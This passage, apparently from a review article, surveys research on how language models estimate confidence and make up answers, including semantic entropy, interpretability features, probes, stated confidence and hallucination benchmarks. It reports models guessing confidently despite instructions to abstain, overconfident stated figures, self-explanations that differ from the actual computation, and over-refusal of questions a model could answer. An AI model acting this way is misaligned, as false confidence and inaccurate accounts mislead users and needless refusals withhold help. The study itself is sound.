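Calibration transferred worse than ranking did. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low probabilities to nearly all the missing-word questions. Its Brier score on them was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

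P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without added context. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A high P(IK) could mean that the model has information about itself, or only that the question is easy for any model. To separate these, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, A and B, with different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 41% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. Each model's predictions therefore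 contained a little information specific to that model.

The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's results as well as A did (AUROC 0.863 for both), and predicted its own results somewhat better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). P(IK) therefore probably measures mostly how hard a question is. That is still useful for flagging errors, but it's weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the paper's title suggests. Because the researchers trained the whole model, the result shows that a model can learn to predict its successes, but does not necessarily show that it held this information before the training.

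### Semantic entropy

A method from the University of Oxford needs no such training. It works because a model with no real information about an answer tends to give a different one each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call these arbitrary errors confabulations. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are an example.

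The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

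In the simplest version, which works even when the model's probabilities are hidden, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the samples that fall into group *c*.

Suppose one asks a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and gets ten answers, all worded differently. Six of them mean KRAS G12C, which is correct, three mean KRAS G12D, and one names an unrelated protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

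$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The score would be 0 if all ten answers had meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had meant different things. The grouping matters because counting every wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30 here. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so in this example a user would be warned even if the answer on the screen happened to be right.

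Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six openly available chat models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple math. Its average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a simplified form of P(IK). The simplified P(IK) did worse when its training questions came from a different set, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training questions. Semantic entropy also beat P(True) at finding false claims in 21 biographies written by GPT-4.

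The authors conclude that models are better at recognising what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". In other words, the information is in the spread of answers a model could give, which a user who sees only one answer can't see. An AUROC of 0.79 is useful, but the simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests it is far from enough to remove most errors without also losing many right answers.

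Semantic entropy, as its authors acknowledge, misses any error that a model repeats every time, such as a common misconception it picked up in training. If all ten answers had been KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0, just as if all ten had been right. GPT-4's choice of Presley over Perkins may well be an error of this kind. The method can also raise false alarms. When one model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the grouping step counted these as different answers.

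When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning can carry a similar signal in a single attempt. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a separate program that estimates how likely answers from the model Qwen3-8B are to be right, already adjusted so that its confidence matched accuracy within each topic. Among computer-security answers that it rated 70% to 80% likely to be right, 74.7% were right, so it looked well calibrated. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Using such features of the reasoning to correct the estimates lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. This works whether or not the written reasoning accurately shows how the model reached its answer, as long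 as it consistently correlates with errors.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Other researchers look for the signal inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise.

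Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on two Gemma 2 models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They then looked for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, and found some that did this for all four types. The "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the "known" feature was active on the real names.

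To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model was running, a technique called steering. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Removing the "unknown" feature's influence greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but in one case it led the model to make up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

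Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models, and post-training seems to have given them a new use. A base model gains little from refusing questions, but it does benefit from looking up stored facts only when there are some. Consistent with this, strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, and that attention is a step in retrieving facts about the name.

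The model's own statements made poor use of this information. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Steering with the features shifted its answer slightly in the expected direction. This is fairly direct support for the view that models hold information they fail to express, but the information is about names, and the researchers caution that it may be specific to recalling facts. They also searched an older Gemma chat model for a feature that predicts wrong answers in general. The best one they found, which is also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", reached an AUROC of 0.732.

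Anthropic researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, by tracing how its features affect one another as it produces an answer (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise. It answered "Pickleball" when given the start of a sentence to continue, as one would prompt a base model, but when asked as an assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

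Their explanation is that refusal is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model is replying as an assistant. When the prompt contains a name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. The name Batkin activates no "known entity" features, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines to answer.

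The account predicts that a model will make things up when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, the model said it couldn't name one with confidence.

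Interventions mostly supported this account:

- Strengthening the "known" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes led to uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".
- Weakening them substantially in the Karpathy question eventually produced a refusal.

But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. The evidence that such a circuit exists is good, but it doesn't show how many made-up answers the circuit explains.

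The Karpathy case also shows how limited the signal is. The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which often but not always indicates whether the model knows the answer. The "known" features were weakly active in this case, and a developer might be able to treat such weak activity as a warning, but one example cannot show that this would work in general.

### Whether probes detect truth or familiarity

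A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement or answer is true. Probes often do well on the kind of data they were trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that simple probes separated true from false answers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and did so best in the middle and later layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) infers from earlier results of this type that a model may give a wrong answer even when it could work out the truth. A probe may detect the information halfway through the model but not near the end.

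*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on how a general truth signal could arise. It describes a small model trained on artificial data that first memorised facts and then developed an internal signal separating true statements from false ones. Large models may do something similar, but the experiment shows only that this can happen in a small model.

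For each of five models, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained a detector on each of six subjects and tested it on all six. In every model the detectors did worse outside the subject they were trained on, which suggests that such probes don't detect truth in general. The paper concludes that different subjects involve different neurons.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, likewise found that a signal taken from science exam questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA, the benchmark of plausible falsehoods. They argued at first that hidden states contain more information about correctness than a model uses in its answers. The paper's current title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests that they have changed their minds.

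Part of the signal that probes detect is also available from the confidence visible in a model's output probabilities. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for this confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal across 14 models. The remainder could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

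Question difficulty explains some of the signal, as it did for P(IK). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little beyond difficulty to predictions of which questions the model would get right. They could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Because difficulty is the same for both attempts, this is some of the better evidence for a real correctness signal.

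It's less clear that the signal is about the model itself. *Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that probes can detect a model's hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model that reads its text. These probes can't be using knowledge private to the model that wrote the text, but the study did not test whether probes on that model's own hidden states would do better. The probes also worked on a second set of questions, though the usual cut-off for calling something a hallucination fitted less well there. The study makes no claim about medicine, law or finance.

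Models may have two kinds of signal about whether their answers are true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that the signal depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and comes from patterns in the answer it has just written when it doesn't. A second model could presumably read those patterns too.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to this view in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They gave a Llama model and a Mistral model 12,293 sentences to complete with a fact about a person or thing. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. A large shift meant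 that the answer depended on something the model associated with that name. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an error of this kind, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training data. "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland" is a guess, because the model associates nothing with her name.

In the Llama model, probes separated guesses of the Johnston kind from right answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. For errors of the Obama kind, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer did no better than chance on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.49. The results for Mistral were similar. Cheang and colleagues' conclusion is slightly too strong, since 0.69 is better than chance. The hidden states therefore contain a little information about truth, but far too little to rely on.

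Guesses about unfamiliar subjects made up 84% of the Llama model's errors. Errors based on a real association made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and about 29% on the most popular. People presumably ask more often about popular subjects, so probes are likely to miss a larger share of errors in ordinary use than on a test full of obscure names.

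Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the Llama model to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. After training on guesses about unfamiliar subjects, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but it also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on errors caused by false associations, like the Obama example, it refused only 33% of new ones. They recommend catching these errors by checking answers against outside sources, because the model's hidden states look much the same when it recalls a fact as when it recalls a false association.

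## The view that stated confidence is learned wording, not self-knowledge

Some researchers argue that when someone asks a model how sure it is, it just produces the kind of figure a person might write in reply. Even if the model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right, it may not use that information when it states its confidence.

### What a model could learn about itself

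The argument starts from what training can teach. Pre-training text contains countless examples of people expressing confidence, but no record of how often this particular model is right, since people wrote nearly all of it before the model existed. RLHF adds little, because raters compare individual replies and often can't tell which are true. Once in use, a model normally keeps no tally of which answers turned out to be wrong. It could therefore learn which figures people attach to which kinds of claim without ever learning its own success rate. (Training that rewards checkably correct answers is a partial exception.)

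*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* adds that calibration has to come from outside the model, for example by correcting its confidence against a set of graded answers, and that making models bigger won't change this. It also argues that a model trained to continue text has no natural way to decline, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini abstaining on more than half of SimpleQA. The paper discusses confidence in only one paragraph and relies on other people's experiments. All three authors are affiliated with a firm, Duo Dimensio, and argue for a rival kind of model trained on numerical records, so the view needs better support than this paper provides.

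Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Correctness Models* that human forecasters can record their predictions, see how they turn out and adjust, whereas a language model has no such history. To test how much a history helps, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on graded answers from eight models to predict which answers were right. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it separated Llama3-70B's right answers from its wrong ones much better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. It also predicted the correctness of a larger Qwen model, whose answers it had never trained on, with a lower ECE than that model's own confidence (0.029 against 0.073). The small model presumably stores fewer facts than Llama3-70B, so its advantage probably came from the graded answers.

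An example from arithmetic suggests how a model's account of what it does could differ from what it actually does. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to do addition separately.

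If confidence works the same way, the number a model states could have a different origin from the signals inside it. But the example doesn't show that it does, because a person can be wrong about how they do sums and still know how often they get them right.

### Round numbers

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, on subjects including math, common sense, law and ethics, and to state their confidence in each answer. The stated confidence levels were mostly between 80% and 100% and tended to be multiples of five, much like the ones people give. The average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4. The average AUROC rose only from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4, so even GPT-4's stated confidence did not reliably distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

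A low ECE can hide this problem. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on a set of grade-school math problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the errors.

Agreement among GPT-3.5's sampled answers predicted correctness better than its stated confidence did. On the same math problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, while the share of five sampled answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.927. The gain on law questions was smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656. Xiong and colleagues infer only that models "might be imitating human expressions", and their data don't support much more than that, since someone with excellent self-knowledge would probably give round numbers too.

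Changing the scale is a better test, and Dai and Wang (2026) tried it on six newer models in *Beyond 0–100*. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang then raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence. On this scale, 90 is only 75% of the way from no confidence to certainty. A model that judged how sure it was and then converted the result would have spread its figures over the new range, but the models' figures stayed near the top. The models also still favoured round numbers on odd scales such as 0 to 73. This is good evidence that the choice of figure is partly a habit of wording.

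But the same figures distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On the usual scale, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, well above GPT-4's 0.63 in the earlier study, although the questions were different. A habit of using a few stock figures explains which numbers appear, but not why models use the lower ones more often when they are wrong.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which adding phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I think" to the prompt changed accuracy by more than 80%, and expressions of high certainty lowered it. The survey takes this as a sign that models' stated confidence mimics language in their training data.

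The other, *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026), determined each model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". These probabilities were generally overconfident. For most models, the best-calibrated measure came from rewording the statement five ways and averaging the probabilities, with a zero for any wording that led to a different answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, this cut the calibration error from 0.114 to 0.034. If a model knew the limits of its knowledge, a single wording would presumably be enough to show them.

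Kissling and colleagues also added expressions of confidence to the statements. Adding "possibly" improved calibration fairly consistently, but "I'm 0% confident that" had a weaker and more erratic effect, perhaps because people rarely write such phrases. In two post-trained Gemma models, adding "certainly" made the probabilities less overconfident, when it should do the opposite. These results fit the idea that models handle such expressions by how people use them in text, not by their exact meaning. But the evidence is indirect, because the models weren't describing their own confidence.

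### High confidence on hard questions

If stated confidence were only a habit, it should stay high when the questions get harder. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, compared twelve models on different kinds of question, scoring their stated confidence by the decisions it would lead to. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least *t*. Wu and colleagues score the result by the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with its penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). For one answer with stated confidence *s*, it is

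$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%, so a few very confident errors can outweigh many right answers. A model that never answers scores 0.

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Four of them show the range:

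| | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | BAS | MedQA: accuracy | ECE | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.026 | 0.76 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.026 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 0.705 | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.841 | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.142 | 0.39 |

If GPT-4o was overconfident in every confidence band on SimpleQA, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), or about 92%. It stated roughly the same confidence on MedQA, where it was right more than four times as often. This is much as the learned-wording view predicts.

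GPT-oss-120B was clearly less confident on SimpleQA than on the easier MedQA questions, though still far too confident on SimpleQA. Its average confidence must have been at most about 71% on SimpleQA and at least about 88% on MedQA.

How a model is asked for its confidence also makes a large difference. When Wu and colleagues asked for three possible answers with a probability for each, Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA improved from −2.97 to −0.25. They also corrected the stated figures using a set of graded answers, which is the outside help that *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* describes. This cut GPT-4o-mini's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.886 to 0.036, but raised its BAS only to about zero, no better than never answering. After the correction, a user would know to distrust nearly all of the model's answers to such questions, but would have little idea which few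 were right.

### Evidence that the number reflects something in the model

An early reply came from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, who studied assistants trained with RLHF. They compared stated confidence with answer probabilities, which they estimated by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. For GPT-4, the stated figures had a lower ECE on all three sets of short questions:

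| GPT-4's ECE | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated answer probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped a great deal on the two harder sets, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives. GPT-4 also chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, so it wasn't just repeating one stock expression. Results for the open model Llama 2 were more mixed. Its stated confidence was better calibrated on trivia but worse at identifying which answers to trust.

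*Just Ask for Calibration* used mostly factual questions and found the clearest benefit in calibration, while Xiong and colleagues used mostly reasoning tasks and found the greatest weakness in ranking, so their results conflict less than they seem to. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that estimates based on token probabilities are generally better calibrated than stated ones, so the result for GPT-4 may not be typical.

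Good calibration on trivia would not refute the learned-wording view. People express more doubt about obscure facts than about famous ones, so a model that had learned this pattern could give sensible confidence figures on trivia questions without using any information about its own knowledge.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view more directly by tracing where the stated figure comes from. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a question with the answer it had previously produced, and had it choose a confidence level. They found a representation of confidence at the line break right after the answer, where they argue the model has no information that a confidence level will be requested. The model would not need to compute confidence this early if the stated figure were only a plausible continuation of the text.

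Their most convincing experiment swapped this representation between questions. Moving it from a question the model was unsure about to one it was sure about lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two confident cases had much less effect. Blocking the flow of information showed that the model gathered confidence from the answer, stored it at the line break and retrieved it later. The stored information also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

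Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation". The first word seems well supported, at least for this model. The stated figure depends on something the model computed while processing its answer, so it is not just a guess at what a person would write next. But interventions at the line break had only partial effects, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute. Gemma's stated confidence also had an AUROC of just 0.71, so the self-evaluation was not especially accurate. (All six authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma.)

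### Whether models notice changes inside them

Other researchers have tested more generally whether models can report their internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a Claude model's hidden states. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model named the concept in some trials. Nothing in the prompt indicated the concept, so the model must have been responding to its altered state.

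Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such reports mean. In Lindsey's set-up, the model had to distinguish trials in which its hidden states had been altered from normal ones. It could do this by detecting something odd, without detecting that the oddness was in its own processing. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which left the hidden states alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often reported tampering in these trials too. Even when they could choose the prompt as the explanation, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

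The paper also re-examines experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be predicted from the input, a Llama model's accuracy fell to about the level of always choosing the more common label.

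Singh and colleagues think that existing tests can't establish that models introspect, but they don't conclude that models lack the ability. They think models could probably learn to separate the two kinds of interference. Their standard for introspection is demanding because it requires both a state that varies with the model's confidence and a further representation of that state as the model's own. A weaker standard is enough for someone who only wants warnings about wrong answers, and the results from Gemma may already meet it.

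### Self-knowledge or a guess about difficulty

A confidence figure can come from inside a model without reflecting anything specific to that model. Students leaving an exam may predict their marks quite well from how hard the questions were, without any insight into their own preparation. A model's confidence could likewise be based on how obscure a question is.

The natural test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can with the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this test to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model that wrote a sentence and other models that did not each judge from the sentence and its prompt whether the temperature was high or low. If the other models do just as well, the first model's correct answers are no evidence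 that it has special access to its own state.

*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

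There is also an ordinary explanation for results like Binder's. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models have special access to their own learned concepts, but not that these results show they are aware of their own processing. A model might predict what it would do just by starting to do it.

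The swap test by Kadavath and colleagues suggested that predictions of success mostly track how hard a question is. Xiao and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion with larger models. When the models could see Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged them more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen had learned more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly about as often, at 78.2%.

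The tie in this second comparison is weak evidence about whether either model had self-knowledge. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate. But Xiao and colleagues found similar ties without training the predictors, and in other model families.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that ties are also hard to interpret because similar models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. The three models they studied, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, had matching results on about 80% of factual questions. A perfect predictor of one model's successes would therefore be right about another's about 80% of the time, and any private information could go unnoticed.

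Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Across all questions, probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but on math problems they gave no advantage. The factual advantage grew through the layers, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve a particular fact.

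This is probably the best evidence that models hold some information about their own knowledge beyond the difficulty of the question. The advantage may be overstated, because on these questions a sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that this one will fail. The result also comes from probes, so it doesn't show whether any of this information reaches the confidence a model states. A direct test would use the same kind of question and check whether a model states less confidence when it is wrong and similar models are right.

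The difference matters when a model fails at something that looks easy. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK because of how it receives text, though few people would expect the question to be hard. A model that based its confidence on what people find hard would be highly confident on such a question, and only information about its own weaknesses could lower that confidence.

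## Do newer and more accurate models make up fewer answers?

A model can make up fewer answers because it knows more, or because it declines more often when it doesn't know. Published "hallucination rates" often don't separate the two. Some measure wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is how often a user can expect a false answer. Others count only the questions a model didn't get right, and measure how often it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, which indicates how readily it guesses. The leading models have improved a great deal on the first measure since 2025, but on the second, some have improved and others have got worse.

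### Counting errors and counting guesses

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures the two separately. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as wrong, and a reply saying the model isn't certain counts as an abstention.

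On this test, models answer from memory, without web search or documents. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that guesses is therefore not following these instructions.

The benchmark has two main scores besides accuracy:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

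Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* the number that are partially correct, *i* the number that are wrong and *a* the number of abstentions. The index gives 1 point for a right answer, takes 1 away for a wrong one and runs from −100 to 100. Three hypothetical models show how differently the scores can rank the same results:

| On 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
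|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 36/40 = 90% | 24 |
| Model B | 40 | 15 | 45 | 15/60 = 25% | 25 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 98 | 1/99 = 1% | 0 |

Model A has a much higher hallucination rate than Model B, but it also answers 20 more questions correctly, and the two score about the same on the index. Their similar scores depend on the index deducting only 1 point for each wrong answer. If it deducted 3, Model A would score −48 and Model B −5.

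Model C is useless despite its very low hallucination rate, and a similar model exists. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The index has a milder version of the same problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would have come fourth among the 36 they tested, ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had one of the lowest hallucination rates (26%) but got only 16% of the questions right. Those figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for an index of about −6.

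The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the four questions it now declines, it would have 64 right and the same 36 wrong, but its rate would go up from 90% to 100%. A rising rate is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model has become more willing to guess, and it helps to look at the number of wrong answers too.

Like OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the benchmark uses deliberately hard questions, so its figures are weak evidence about everyday use. It also selects for questions that current models get wrong, so it probably includes some on which models share a misconception. Even a cautious model is unlikely to abstain on those.

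### OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025

The best-known case of newer models doing worse is OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were released in April 2025 and reason at length before they answer. Their system card compares them with the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about public figures. The last two columns below apply the AA-Omniscience formulas to OpenAI's two results for each model, assuming that both are shares of all the questions.

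| PersonQA | Right | Hallucinated | Rate among questions not answered correctly | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% | −12 |

OpenAI's explanation for o3 was that it makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The results match this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1 and 17 more wrong. If a test gives 1 point for each right answer, o3 scores 12 points higher than o1, but if the test also subtracts 1 point for each error, o3 scores 5 points lower.

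This pattern would be expected if scoring encourages models to guess. It doesn't prove that scoring is the cause, because a model could also give more answers for other reasons, such as longer reasoning that produces more candidate answers. The o4-mini result is harder to justify, because o4-mini is smaller and had less knowledge than o1, so it should have abstained more often, but it abstained less.

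### From late 2025 to September 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate of 81% implies an index of about −10.

Neither general ability nor a recent release date predicted a good score on the index. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which were newer and stronger on most other tests. However, Artificial Analysis notes in its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that larger models did tend to know more.

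The leaderboard usually reports accuracy and the index, and one can work out the rest from these. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy in early September 2026 with 67%, and its index was 43. The index is the share right minus the share wrong, so 67 − 43 = 24% of its answers were wrong. It failed to get 33% of the questions right, and 24/33 is about 73%. Artificial Analysis gives 72.6%, so the method works. The table does the same for other leading models, all on the original questions:

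| Model and date of the figures | Right | Index | Wrong (derived) | Hallucination rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 5 | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026 | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

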